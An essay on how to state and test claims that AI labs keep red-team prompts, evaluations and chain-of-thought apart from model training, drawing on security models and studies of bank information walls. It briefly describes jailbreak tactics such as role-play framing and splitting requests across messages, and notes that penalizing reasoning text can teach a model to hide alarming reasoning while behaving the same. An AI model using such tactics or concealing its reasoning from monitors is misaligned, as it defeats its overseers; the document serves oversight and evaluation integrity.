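# How to verify that an information wall inside an AI lab holds

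## Information walls that AI labs say they have

An information wall is a stated rule that certain information held by one group or system in an organisation does not reach another. A company that builds AI models might say that the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses keep their prompts from the people who train it. Here the prompts are the protected information, and the training staff and the software they run are the far side of the wall. The trainers need some information about the weaknesses to fix them, so the rule will usually include a permitted crossing, such as a written summary. Protected information that reaches the far side in any other way, by accident or on purpose, is a leak.

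The idea comes from securities firms, where people have long called it a "Chinese wall" or a firewall. One department of a bank may be advising a company on an unannounced merger while another trades the company's shares. A trader who hears of the merger can profit at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade. So firms give advisers and traders separate offices and files, and keep lists of shares that staff may not trade. In the United States, the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988 requires brokers and dealers to write and enforce policies against the misuse of nonpublic information.

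AI labs use information walls for other purposes. Much of what they write about these walls concerns tests, because developers learn little from testing a model that they have trained on the answers. Labs also want their staff to report safety problems, which people do more readily if the report can't be used against them. Labs have secrets to protect too, above all a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and which a thief could copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a web page about its safety practices called the Transparency Hub. It describes "two-party controls" on the company's models, which prevent any one person from accessing them alone, and a check on each user's access.

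### How labs train and test a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader can be ordinary code, such as tests run on a program the model wrote, or another model. Google's 2025 technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes two graders that work together. One is a reward model trained on people's preferences between competing answers, and the other is a "Critic" model that marks each answer against a written rubric.

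A grader can base rewards on anything it sees, so a lab might wall off the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If the grader reads that text and penalizes anything alarming, the model may learn to write less alarming reasoning while behaving much as before. Researchers would then lose one of their better ways of noticing problems.

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. A red teamer might take a request that the model refuses and rewrite it as a scene from a play, or spread it over ten innocent-looking messages. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. Google also has an automated version, in which some Gemini models carry out attacks, others score the results, and the attacking models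 use the scores to improve their attacks.

A held-out set is a set of test questions that developers keep out of training, so that the model's score reflects ability and not prior exposure. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one in ten of all possible trick prompts. If a red team writes 200 such prompts, about 20 will draw harmful answers. If developers then add those 20 to the training data with refusals attached, the next run of the same test will probably show no failures, while the failure rate on new prompts could still be close to one in ten, a problem that machine-learning researchers call overfitting.

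In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation's results can have a similar effect to copying the evaluation's prompts into the training data. A developer who knows only that the model did badly on role-play prompts, and who keeps adding role-play data until the score improves, is also training for the test. A summary of results can therefore reveal some of the information the wall was meant to withhold.

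### Reporting line, access and use

Labs' statements about walls tend to run together a separate reporting line, a limit on access and a limit on use.

A separate reporting line means the testers have a different boss from the developers. This protects the testers' judgement, since a manager who is eager to ship the model has less power to make them soften a finding. It doesn't protect the information itself, because testers in another department can still save their prompts in a folder that the whole company can open.

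A limit on access keeps people or software on the other side of the wall from getting the information. For example, developers have no permission to open the folder, or the grading software never receives the reasoning text. The limit can exist without any separation on the organisation chart, even between two people who share a manager and a desk.

A limit on use leaves the information readable but forbids certain uses of it, such as training on it or counting it in somebody's performance review. The 1988 act on securities trading takes this approach, since it concerns misuse. The firms' barriers mostly limit access instead, because a trader who never heard of a merger cannot have traded on that knowledge. If he did hear of it, anyone checking has to take his word that he ignored it.

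The three also require different evidence. A checker can verify the reporting line from an organisation chart, and access from permissions and logs. To verify use, the checker needs to know what went into a training run or a decision, which is generally much harder to reconstruct.

### Google's red teams

*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card (the fact sheet that a lab publishes with a model) from September, says that "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team" do the company's manual red teaming. It adds, "High-level findings are fed back to the model team." The card contains nothing else about the separation.

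Both of Google's sentences would still be true if every developer on the Gemini team had read every red-team transcript. The phrase about sitting outside the development team describes a reporting line, and the sentence about findings describes information that is allowed to cross the wall. Google doesn't say that only high-level findings go back to the developers, and it doesn't mention prompts or transcripts. Most readers will infer that the prompts are withheld, which is reasonable because there would be little point in writing "high-level" if the developers received everything.

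"High-level" is also undefined. It could mean a paragraph of conclusions, or a table of failure rates for forty kinds of attack, which a competent developer could use to build a good deal of targeted training data.

The wording has been fairly stable, apart from one change that bears on the reporting line. The same two sentences appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), from November of that year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, adds that the specialists work "in Google's Trust & Safety organization". This is more useful because it names a department, which has its own vice president, and an outsider could ask whether the specialists belong to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, and the September card omit the phrase. An editor may simply have cut it, and the omission is not evidence that the teams moved.

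Google has made a stronger statement about a different subject, its "assurance evaluations". A group outside the development team runs these tests on the trained model to inform the decision whether to release it. In *Gemini 2.5*, the company writes that high-level findings from these tests also go back to the developers, but adds that "individual prompt sets are held-out to prevent overfitting". This comes much closer to a wall around the prompts, though it is still ambiguous. In machine learning, "held-out" normally means that nobody trains on the data, which would still let developers see the prompts. But because the sentence contrasts the prompts with findings that do go back, it could equally mean that the developers never see the prompts.

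It is unclear whether the held-out clause ever covered human red teaming. The 2025 technical report has a sentence about child-safety launch thresholds under assurance evaluations, and the later cards have almost the same sentence under "Human Red Teaming Results". The later heading may therefore be at least partly a new name for the old one, with the clause about prompt sets omitted. Or the two may always have been separate exercises, in which case the clause never applied to human red teaming. Either way, Google does not repeat the clause in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro or for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, so quoting it as a current promise about red-team prompts would be a mistake.

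In automated red teaming, by contrast, Google deliberately uses the failures that its attacking models find to improve both evaluations and training data. It reports that the method produces thousands of informative examples an hour. For the training stage that uses example answers, Google also collects adversarial prompts, partly from other models and partly from "human interactions", but does not say who the humans are. It would therefore be false to say that no red-team prompts reach the people who train Gemini, though it might be true that prompts from the human specialists do not reach them.

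For the full account of its evaluation approach, Google refers readers of the 3.8 card to the 3.7 card, then to the 3.6 card, and finally to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page also lists newer cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. Because a phrase can appear in the cards and disappear within two months, a check has to start from the card for the model in question.

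### What Anthropic has put in writing

Anthropic's stated walls around training mostly limit how information is used. The company treats its outer layer of oversight (monitoring and audits) as a "test set" and does not train against it, though staff sometimes act on the findings. It also does not train against a model's chain of thought, with two disclosed exceptions, and it keeps public datasets used in its alignment tests out of training.

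Outside evaluators have a different kind of arrangement. They reach the model over the internet, through settings under which Anthropic stores none of the content, so no developer can look it up later. These settings apply only "when eligible", and the hub has no explanation of which evaluations qualify.

The table sorts the statements by what each lab has committed itself to in so many words.

| Stated wall | Source | Separate reporting line | Limit on access | Limit on use |
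|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming of Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Yes | At most implied, by "high-level" | No |
| Assurance evaluations of Gemini 2.5 | *Gemini 2.5* | Yes | On one reading of "held-out" | Yes |
| Oversight kept as a "test set" | Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought kept out of training signals | Anthropic | No | No | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Outside evaluators' prompts | Anthropic | Evaluators belong to other organisations | Yes, "when eligible" | No |
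| Employees' safety reports | Anthropic | No | Confidentiality, and one anonymous channel | A policy against retaliation |

### Safety reports and performance reviews

The last row of the table does not cover whether a safety report can count in the reporter's next performance review, which an employee might care about a good deal. A lab could expressly rule this out. Anthropic's public summary of its whistleblowing policy offers confidentiality so that staff can raise concerns "without fear of retaliation", but it does not mention performance reviews, pay or promotion. The full policy may go further. The summary covers only Anthropic, so it does not show whether OpenAI, Google or any other lab has expressly made this promise to its own staff.

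A ban on retaliation depends on motive, because a manager breaks it by marking someone down because of a safety report. A manager who has sincerely come to find the reporter difficult, or who notes that she finished little in the month she spent documenting a problem, can lower her rating without thinking of it as punishment. A rule that kept safety reports out of reviews would bar the report as an input whatever the manager's motive, and a checker could at least compare the written review with the report. Confidentiality helps only where the manager does not already know who made the report. Anthropic describes one of the three main channels it lists as anonymous. Another is a general forum for sharing concerns, and a manager writing reviews in December may well remember who posted there in March.

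## Turning a stated wall into a claim that can be tested

A check needs a claim that could turn out to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can support claims about their work, describes verifiable claims as those "sufficiently precise to be falsifiable". Google DeepMind's statement that high-level red-team findings go back to the model team doesn't qualify, because it stays true whatever else the team receives.

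Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its first technical report on the Gemini models, that the datasets for its assurance evaluations were "strictly held out" and that *only* high-level insights went back into training. Because of the word *only*, a single test prompt in the training data would disprove the claim. A checker would still have to ask what counts as an insight, which staff the promise covers, and how long it lasts.

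### The parts of a testable claim

Whoever writes the claim must first define the protected information, including which altered versions of the original documents count. A red-team prompt translated into Portuguese, or rewritten to replace a chemist with a pharmacist, can be just as useful for training as the original. If the claim covers only exact copies, a developer can train on paraphrases without making it false.

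The claim next has to identify who holds the material, because a checker needs to know where it starts out before looking for where it went. A full answer would cover the department, any contractors, storage folders and any software that keeps a copy. The model under attack may run on servers that log every prompt, and the developers may maintain those servers.

The claim should define the receiving side of the wall with similar care. "The model team" might mean the forty people who choose training data or everyone who has ever changed the training code. The definition should also cover software, because a program that gathers training data from company folders can pick up a prompt without anyone reading it. A vice-president who manages both teams is on both sides of the wall, so the claim should state what she may pass on.

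The writer specifies the form, author and recipients of each permitted crossing. Findings can reach more groups than a short public statement suggests. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the teams deploying the models also received findings from the assurance evaluations, which they used for protections such as safety filters, and Google's Responsibility & Safety Council received the results as part of its release review. Information can reach the developers through any of these recipients.

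Most walls need exceptions. A red teamer who gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent will probably want to show a developer the exact prompt right away. The claim should name the person who can approve exceptions, preferably someone outside the model team, and require a dated record of each one. Without that record, a checker who finds a prompt on the developers' side of the wall can't tell whether sharing it was approved or it leaked.

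The period is easy to set too short. Google DeepMind based Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a test prompt had entered the older model's training data, it could have affected the newer model's score even if the wall held throughout the newer model's development. A claim about a model should therefore also cover the training of any model its developers started from, or the lab should say that it doesn't.

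The writer also has to define what counts as a leak. If a developer has permission to open the red team's folder but never does, a wall that limits access has already failed, but one that limits use is still intact. The writer also has to decide whether it counts as a leak when someone pastes a prompt into a chat by mistake and deletes it an hour later. Such cases are best settled before anyone looks at the evidence, because a lab that has just found a stray prompt has an incentive to decide that stray prompts don't count.

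### Noninterference

Computer science has an exact version of the idea that information stays on one side of a line, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls noninterference. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Goguen and Meseguer treated a system as a machine that takes commands from its users and shows each user some output. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible sequence of user commands, deleting G's commands and rerunning the machine from the start leaves the output seen by every user in H unchanged. For example, if the red team is G and creates a file, a developer in H who asks for that file must get the same "not found" reply as if it had never existed. Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover entirely manual systems too, so the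 output can include meetings and paper memos, as long as the person applying the definition remembers to include them.

Complete noninterference would rule out the red team's summary as well. But Goguen and Meseguer also defined a policy in which two groups may affect each other only through a named channel. For an information wall, this means that if the permitted crossings stay the same, changing the protected information must not change anything the far side sees or does. If two sets of prompts would lead the red team to the same summary, word for word, the developers' work should be the same whichever set the red team uses. In a swap test, a checker makes such a change and looks for any difference on the far side.

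People don't behave identically from one week to the next, and training software uses random numbers, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Write S for the protected information, C for the permitted crossings, and Y for everything the far side sees or does. The wall holds if

P(Y = y | S = s, C = c) = P(Y = y | S = s′, C = c)

for every outcome y, every crossing c, and every pair s and s′ that could both have led to c. The checker should set S and not merely observe it. Red teamers and developers who have read the same blog post about a new attack may well produce matching prompts and training data without any leak.

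No real organisation would meet this standard exactly. A red team that has found a promising lead may use more computing power and slow the developers' jobs by a second or two. The definition counts that as interference, though it shouldn't concern anyone. A checker also couldn't confirm exact equality. If two identical processes each produce some outcome half the time, and the checker runs each one 1,000 times, the two rates will commonly differ by about 2 percentage points by chance.

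A practical claim therefore includes a tolerance, usually written ε, which is the most that the two probabilities may differ for any event on the far side. With ε = 0.02, someone who watched only the far side and had to guess which of two equally likely prompt sets the red team had used would be right at most 51% of the time. The same tolerance would also permit a wall that leaks the whole prompt set one time in 50 and nothing the rest of the time. For red-team prompts, it probably makes sense to set a tolerance for faint influences but permit no verbatim copies.

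The definition also shows why a log with no forbidden events isn't enough to show that the wall holds. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, an overview of the field, says that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". A log records only what happened, but noninterference also depends on what would have happened if the prompts had been different. If a developer adds Portuguese role-play data in March, that isn't suspicious in itself. It points to a leak only if he did it because of the red team's prompts, rather than the summary or his own judgement.

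### What a person has already seen

In an office, it is often easier to control what people read than to measure the effects of what they read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a 1989 paper by Brewer and Nash based on the walls in financial firms, sets out rules for controlling it. In their model, what a person may see next depends on what they have already seen. The firm sorts its clients into classes of competitors. A new analyst may open any client's files, but once she has opened Oil Company A's, she can't open Oil Company B's. She can still open a bank's files, because the bank competes with neither.

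To apply the rule, the firm's computer has to keep a table of who has opened what. Brewer and Nash imagine that an analyst falls sick and management wants a colleague to take over one of his clients. Whether the rule permits this depends on what the colleague has already read, which a list of current permissions doesn't show.

AI labs face the same difficulty when staff change jobs. An engineer who writes red-team prompts in the spring and joins the model team in June will lose access to the red team's folder. A permissions check in July will find nothing wrong, though she may remember many of the prompts. A Brewer–Nash rule would bar her from choosing training data for that model because of what she had already read.

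Brewer and Nash also dealt with leaks through an intermediary. An analyst could read Oil Company A's files and copy something into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could find it. To prevent this, their model bars anyone who can read one client's undisguised information from writing to another client's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the rule lets a person write to only one object, and only during the early states of the system. A lab that applied the rule strictly would have to stop red teamers from posting in any chat channel that developers read.

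### The red-team claim, rewritten

The table fills in each part for the claim that only high-level red-team findings reach the model team. The lab, its model M and the numbers are hypothetical.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Protected information | Every prompt that the human red team writes for model M, the transcripts, and any translation or close paraphrase |
| Holder | The 30 members of the red team, two contractors, one storage folder and the logs of the test servers |
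| Far side | Everyone who can change M's training data or reward code, and the software that collects the data |
| Permitted crossings | One report a month from the head of the red team, of at most two pages, with failure rates for up to five broad kinds of harm and no example prompts |
| Exceptions | The head of security may release a prompt for an urgent fix, must record the date and recipient, and removes that prompt from later tests |
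| Period | From the start of training of the model on which M is based until M's release |
| Leak | Any protected item that a person or program on the far side opens, receives or trains on, except through a report or a recorded exception |

This wording is much clumsier than "high-level findings are fed back". But a checker can now prove the claim false by finding a single unrecorded prompt in a training file, and the lab can't reply that it meant something else by "model team".

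### How a summary can give away the prompts

The limit of five broad kinds of harm makes it harder for developers to overfit to the test. Suppose the red team instead divides its 200 prompts into forty kinds of attack, with five prompts of each kind, and the model fails on 20 of the prompts. If the monthly report gives only the overall failure rate of 10%, the developers know that the model has a problem but have to find it themselves. If the report gives all forty rates, and they are 100% for four kinds of attack and zero for the rest, the developers know the result of every prompt. They can then have a language model write a thousand examples of each of the four kinds, train on those, and overfit to the test almost as if they had read the prompts.

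A short description of a test prompt can do as much damage as the prompt itself. The sentence "The model gives out sedative doses when the request comes from a nurse in a stage play" quotes no prompt, but a competent developer could use it to write something close enough to the original to train on. Frequent reports make this worse, because developers can keep adjusting the training until the score improves.

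Neither formal model solves this. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded cases in which people use information they are allowed to have to infer information they are not. Brewer and Nash let "sanitized" information circulate freely and assumed that sanitizing works, adding that it had in practice. They were thinking mainly of hiding which company a figure came from, and a firm with enough data may well manage that. But a red-team report has to reveal something about the attacks for developers to fix anything, so the lab can only decide how much to reveal.

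The purpose of the wall helps with that decision. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a 2025 model card, says the assurance prompts are held out to prevent overfitting and to keep the results useful for decisions. To test a summary against those aims, a checker could give it, and nothing else, to a separate group of developers and have them train a copy of the model. The checker would then compare the copy's failure rate on the red team's prompts with its rate on new prompts from people who haven't read the summary. If both rates started at 10%, and fell to 1% on the red team's prompts but only to 8% on the new ones, then the summary gave the developers most of the information the wall was meant to withhold.

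### Design tests and operating tests

A design test checks whether the wall would work if everyone and everything followed it, and an operating test checks whether it did work over a stated period. For the claim in the table, a design test would include reading the folder's permissions and trying to open the folder from a developer's account. An operating test would include reviewing the folder's access logs, the monthly reports as the developers received them, and a sample of training files.

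A wall can pass one test and fail the other. Even if the permissions are set correctly, a red teamer may paste a prompt into a chat with developers. Or the whole company may have permission to open the folder, while the logs show that no developer ever did. In that case the lab has been lucky, and the clean logs are poor evidence that the wall will hold next year.

Goguen and Meseguer pointed out that someone must verify both that a software design satisfies the security policy and that the code satisfies the design. Those two steps may be nearly enough for a purely automatic system, since a program that follows its design today will generally do so tomorrow. People behave less consistently, so a wall that depends on them needs evidence from the period the claim covers.

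### How much a clean sample proves

Operating tests often rely on samples, because there is usually too much material to inspect closely. Suppose that a share p of the items on the far side contain leaked material, and that the checker inspects n items chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. Detection power is the probability that a test finds a leak of a given size if the leak exists. Here it is the probability of finding at least one leaked item:

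detection power = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items contain leaked material, a checker who inspects 100 items has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, so more than a third of such checks would miss the leak.

The same formula also shows how large a leaked share a clean sample could have missed. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. A checker who finds no leaks in n items can therefore give 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the leaked share. For 300 clean items the bound is 1%. If the share were 1% or more, a checker would find a leak in a sample of this size at least 95 times in 100. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the share is below 1%.

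| Items inspected | Detection power if 1% leaked | Detection power if 0.1% leaked | 95% upper bound if no leak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | about 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | about 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | about 0.1% |

A low upper bound doesn't rule out a serious leak. In a collection of 100,000 training files, a bound of 1% allows up to 1,000 leaked files, and a single file could contain all 200 of the red team's prompts. Random sampling is suited to recurring faults, such as a bug that shows a grader the model's reasoning in a small share of training episodes, but it will almost always miss a single bad file.

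The formula also requires that the checker recognise every leaked item in the sample. If someone has paraphrased the prompts and the checker spots only half of the leaked items, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

A checker who samples in batches can miss clustered leaks. Suppose the developers receive the same number of files on each of 180 days, and every file from two days contains leaked material. A random sample of 300 files from the whole period has a 96% chance of including at least one leaked file. If the checker saves time by picking ten days at random and reading 30 files from each, the chance falls to 11%. The checker still reads 300 files but makes only ten independent choices, fewer than the formula requires.

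The sample also has to be random and drawn from everything the claim covers. If the lab chooses which files to hand over, the 3/n rule doesn't apply. If the checker samples email at random but the developers mostly use chat, the bound holds only for email.

Someone who leaks on purpose and knows which items the checker will inspect can keep the leaked material out of those items. The check then has no chance of detecting the leak, however large the sample size n is. The checker can make this harder by drawing the sample after the period ends, from records that neither team can alter. These precautions don't help if a red teamer repeats a prompt in conversation, because that leaves no record to sample.

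## How walls inside organisations leak and what they cost

A checker can't read every file or hear every conversation, so it helps to know where walls have failed before. Sociologists and management researchers have studied how organisations keep secrets, partly by interviewing the people who keep them. Economists have measured whether secrets cross the walls inside banks, where a well-timed share purchase can be a sign of a leak.

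### Rules, gossip and paper policies

Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, sorted the ways a firm can protect its knowledge from rivals into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. An AI lab could use all three on an internal wall by forbidding red teamers to share their prompts, making part of their pay depend on obeying, or moving them to another building with its own servers. A rule is easy to write, but a red teamer can break it in a few seconds. A separate building is much harder to leak from, though it also keeps apart people who have good reasons to talk. Pay can also weaken a wall, as it did when banks paid stock analysts partly for helping to win investment-banking business. Liebeskind concluded that keeping secrets in these ways is difficult and costly, so a checker should be a little suspicious of a wall that seems to have cost the lab nothing.

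Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* distinguishes formal secrecy, which an organisation officially approves, from informal secrecy, such as confidential gossip, which relies on social norms. A written rule is an example of formal secrecy. The book's examples come partly from Costas and Grey's own research in a state intelligence agency and several professional services firms. They use the examples to illustrate their ideas, not to measure how often secrets escape.

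Informal secrecy can undermine the formal kind. If a red teamer tells a friend on the model team about a clever attack and asks him to keep it quiet, he may well do so, which helps hide the leak. Costas and Grey also describe "public secrecy", in which everyone involved knows something and nobody mentions it. If the whole model team knows that red-team prompts circulate, a checker who asks about it in a meeting will probably hear nothing.

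Costas and Grey add that people can come to value information because it is secret, and that organisations with an ingrained culture of secrecy hide more than they need to. This can weaken a wall, because staff who see the date of the office party marked confidential will probably take the label less seriously on a red-team transcript.

Even people who respect a confidentiality rule can find that it conflicts with other demands of their job. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* examines how employees respond to this tension. Some follow the rule, some break it, and some try to reconcile it with those demands. Suppose a developer has to fix a model by Friday and asks a red teamer for the prompt that caused a failure. She might refuse, or paste the prompt into a chat. She might also describe it so closely that he can write his own version, and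 feel that she has kept to the rule.

Sometimes managers never expected the rule to change anything. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect to see them. When a structure gets in the way of the work, managers keep it on paper and let the work go on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff can then use protected information every day under a policy that forbids it, as Amazon employees reportedly did with data on independent sellers. The article is theoretical and offers no measurements, but it predicts that such organisations will avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. A checker can therefore ask when the lab last tested its own wall and what it found, since having no recorded violations could mean either that the wall is very good or that nobody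 has looked.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) describes another kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated purpose. For example, a red team might never release a prompt but still reveal too much in its summaries. Logs and file searches would show no violation, so the checker would have to test the summaries.

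### Measuring leaks inside banks

The most detailed measurement of a wall comes from Germany, where large banks both lend to companies and trade shares on their own account. Companies tell their banks things they haven't told the public. EU law lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information, provided that effective internal barriers keep that information from the traders.

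Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, tested these walls by combining a register of bank loans with a record of bank trades, which different agencies held and supervisors had not linked before. The sample covers 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017, with about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports and mergers. For each event, they identified the banks that were the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. They compared these lenders' trades in the company's shares before the news with other banks' trades in the same shares, and with the lenders' own trades in other companies in the same industry.

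One of their measures counts a trade as suspicious if the bank bought before good news and sold afterwards, or the reverse for bad news. A bank that flipped a coin each time would do this in 25% of cases. For unscheduled announcements about earnings or dividends that moved the share price by more than 2%, banks without a lending relationship did it in 25.8% of cases. A lending relationship added 6.2 percentage points, for a total of about 32%.

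The lending banks also made roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading each borrower's shares than from trading other companies' shares, on which they made about nothing on average. Each bank had an average of 11 such borrowers in a given quarter, so the difference came to about €4.4 million per bank per quarter.

A leak of this size involves a lot of money but is hard to detect in a small sample. Among 100 trades, a checker would expect about 32 suspicious ones with the leak and 26 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have a 95% chance of detecting the leak with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need nearly 600 independent trades, even if she knew the no-leak rate exactly.

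Haselmann and colleagues found that a bank had an advantage in trading a company's shares only while it was a major lender to that company, not before the relationship began or after it ended. Expertise in the company's industry would be an innocent explanation, but a bank would hardly lose that expertise when a loan is repaid. The advantage was also about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the borrower has just had to give the bank fresh information.

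Their most convincing test used events that involved two companies, such as a merger between a bank's borrower and a company the bank did not lend to. The bank's trades in the second company's shares were suspicious about 20 percentage points more often before these joint events, but the bank had no measurable advantage before that company's other news. This is close to a swap test, because the bank and the shares stay the same while the bank's access to protected information changes. The researchers couldn't control when that access changed, and there were relatively few joint events, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for this pattern.

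### How the information may have crossed

None of this shows who told whom. Loan officers and traders may simply have talked. Haselmann and colleagues also suggest a less obvious route through the bank's risk managers, who have to see both loans and trading positions to limit the bank's total losses. Suppose a trader has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the loan officers learn that the borrower is about to announce good news. A risk manager who knows both facts might lower the amount the trader may bet. The trader may guess why without being told. Even if she doesn't, she has to buy shares before the announcement to reduce her bet, so the protected information has changed what she does.

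The trades fit this account. Banks that had bet against a borrower bought its shares before unexpected good news, and banks that owned a borrower's shares sold them before bad news. The researchers acknowledge that a direct tip from a loan officer could have produced the same pattern.

They also found signs of concealment. Banks built suspicious positions in their borrowers' shares through many small trades, a style they adopted when the lending relationship began. The banks' advantage disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German regulator had disclosed involved price moves of that size. Small trades also help a buyer avoid pushing up the price, so they aren't proof that anyone was hiding from the regulator. Still, a checker should avoid telling staff the threshold above which she will investigate.

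### Other evidence from finance

Investment funds can face the same temptation when they own part of a company's loan and also trade its shares. When a company renegotiates a loan, it typically explains its finances to all the lenders in a private call. In *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that funds that took part in these renegotiations and then traded the company's shares outperformed both other managers and their own trades in other shares by about 5.4% a year. The two comparisons make it harder to attribute the gains to a skilled manager or an unusual company.

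The timing of the trades is less certain because, in their 2007 draft, Ivashina and Sun could see the funds' holdings only at the end of each quarter. They had to assume that the funds traded straight after the renegotiation. They describe the funds' walls as paper procedures, softer than the physical separation that people associate with banks. Their results don't compare the two kinds of wall, though the comparison would be worth testing.

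Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, studied mutual funds that belong to the same group as a bank. After the bank made a loan, these funds bought more of the borrower's shares than unaffiliated funds did. These holdings beat the funds' other holdings in the same industry by up to 1.6% a month. The pattern appeared mostly in funds near the lending bank and in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman concluded that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintances. A fund near the bank may also be near the borrower and learn about it independently, but that wouldn't easily explain why the buying followed the loan.

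The amount of information behind the wall seems to matter too. According to *Do Bank Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending*, a summary of research on banks' stock analysts, the analysts forecast a borrower's earnings more accurately when their bank had arranged the loan, but not when it had only contributed money. The improvement was greater for companies with more undisclosed bad news. A checker with little time should therefore start with the information that people on the other side would gain most from knowing, such as the prompts the model still fails.

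Both information and pressure can cross a wall. Lehar and Randl (2006), in *Chinese Walls in German Banks*, compared analysts' forecasts from 1994 to 2001 for German companies with and without long-term ties to the analyst's bank. When a company had such ties, the bank's analysts published favourable and more accurate forecasts if the market was too pessimistic, but kept bad news to themselves if it was too optimistic. Experience with the company wouldn't explain this difference, because it would help with bad news as much as with good. Lehar and Randl think the analysts didn't want to endanger the bank's relationship with its client. A red team could face similar pressure shortly before a release, even if none of its prompts leak.

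This pressure can also hide a leak from anyone who looks only at overall returns. *Asset Management Within Commercial Banking Groups* (Ferreira, Matos and Pires) found that funds run by banking groups underperformed unaffiliated funds by 0.92 percentage points a year. The shortfall was greater among funds that invested heavily in the bank's lending clients, which suggests that managers were supporting the lending business at their investors' expense. *Asset Management and Investment Banking (Digest Summary)* (Emory, 2013) describes research which found that ownership by an investment bank lowered funds' returns by 0.46 percentage points a year. These results are evidence against the idea that banks' funds are generally better at investing. They don't show that the walls held, because a fund could profit from an occasional tip and lose more by supporting the bank's clients.

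*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) provides the best evidence against such leaks. It uses brokers' trading records to test whether investment banks' clients profited from what the banks knew as takeover advisers, underwriters or lenders, and finds little sign that they did. The paper infers that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in traceable ways. This is compatible with the German result, since a bank may be more willing to trade on a secret for its own account than to pass it to a client. It also leaves open whether the clients never received the information or were too cautious to trade on it.

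The number of studies on each side is a poor guide to how often walls fail, partly because a leak is easier to publish than the absence of one. AI labs also differ from banks. A developer who sees a red-team prompt gets a better test score rather than an immediate profit, and there is no market price that would reveal the effect. Still, the German study shows that a wall in a heavily regulated industry can leak for years without the supervisor noticing.

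### What walls cost

The most common problem walls cause is duplicated work. If red teamers can't discuss their prompts with developers, they may spend two weeks exploring a weakness the developers have already found. Walls can also keep information about a danger from the only people who would recognise it.

The American project to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War has well-known examples of both leaks and costs. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman said that staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were purifying uranium without knowing that water slows neutrons down, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction. They were handling the uranium in ways that could have caused a disaster, until a visiting physicist noticed and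 Feynman went to explain the danger.

Feynman also recalled a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months and invented better methods. This account relies on Feynman's memory, and he had just taken over the group, so the change in management may explain some of the improvement. The secrecy also didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, because he needed the information for his job and was allowed to have it.

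Staff may also think a wall forbids more than it does. In August 2001 the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. An agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing asked to join the search, but an analyst at headquarters told him he couldn't because of the wall between intelligence work and criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that she had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part. Mihdhar was one of the 9/11 hijackers. Nobody can know whether the agent would have found him in time, but the case is a good reason to test whether staff know what they *may* share. A checker could give ten red teamers the same hypothetical request from a developer and compare their answers.

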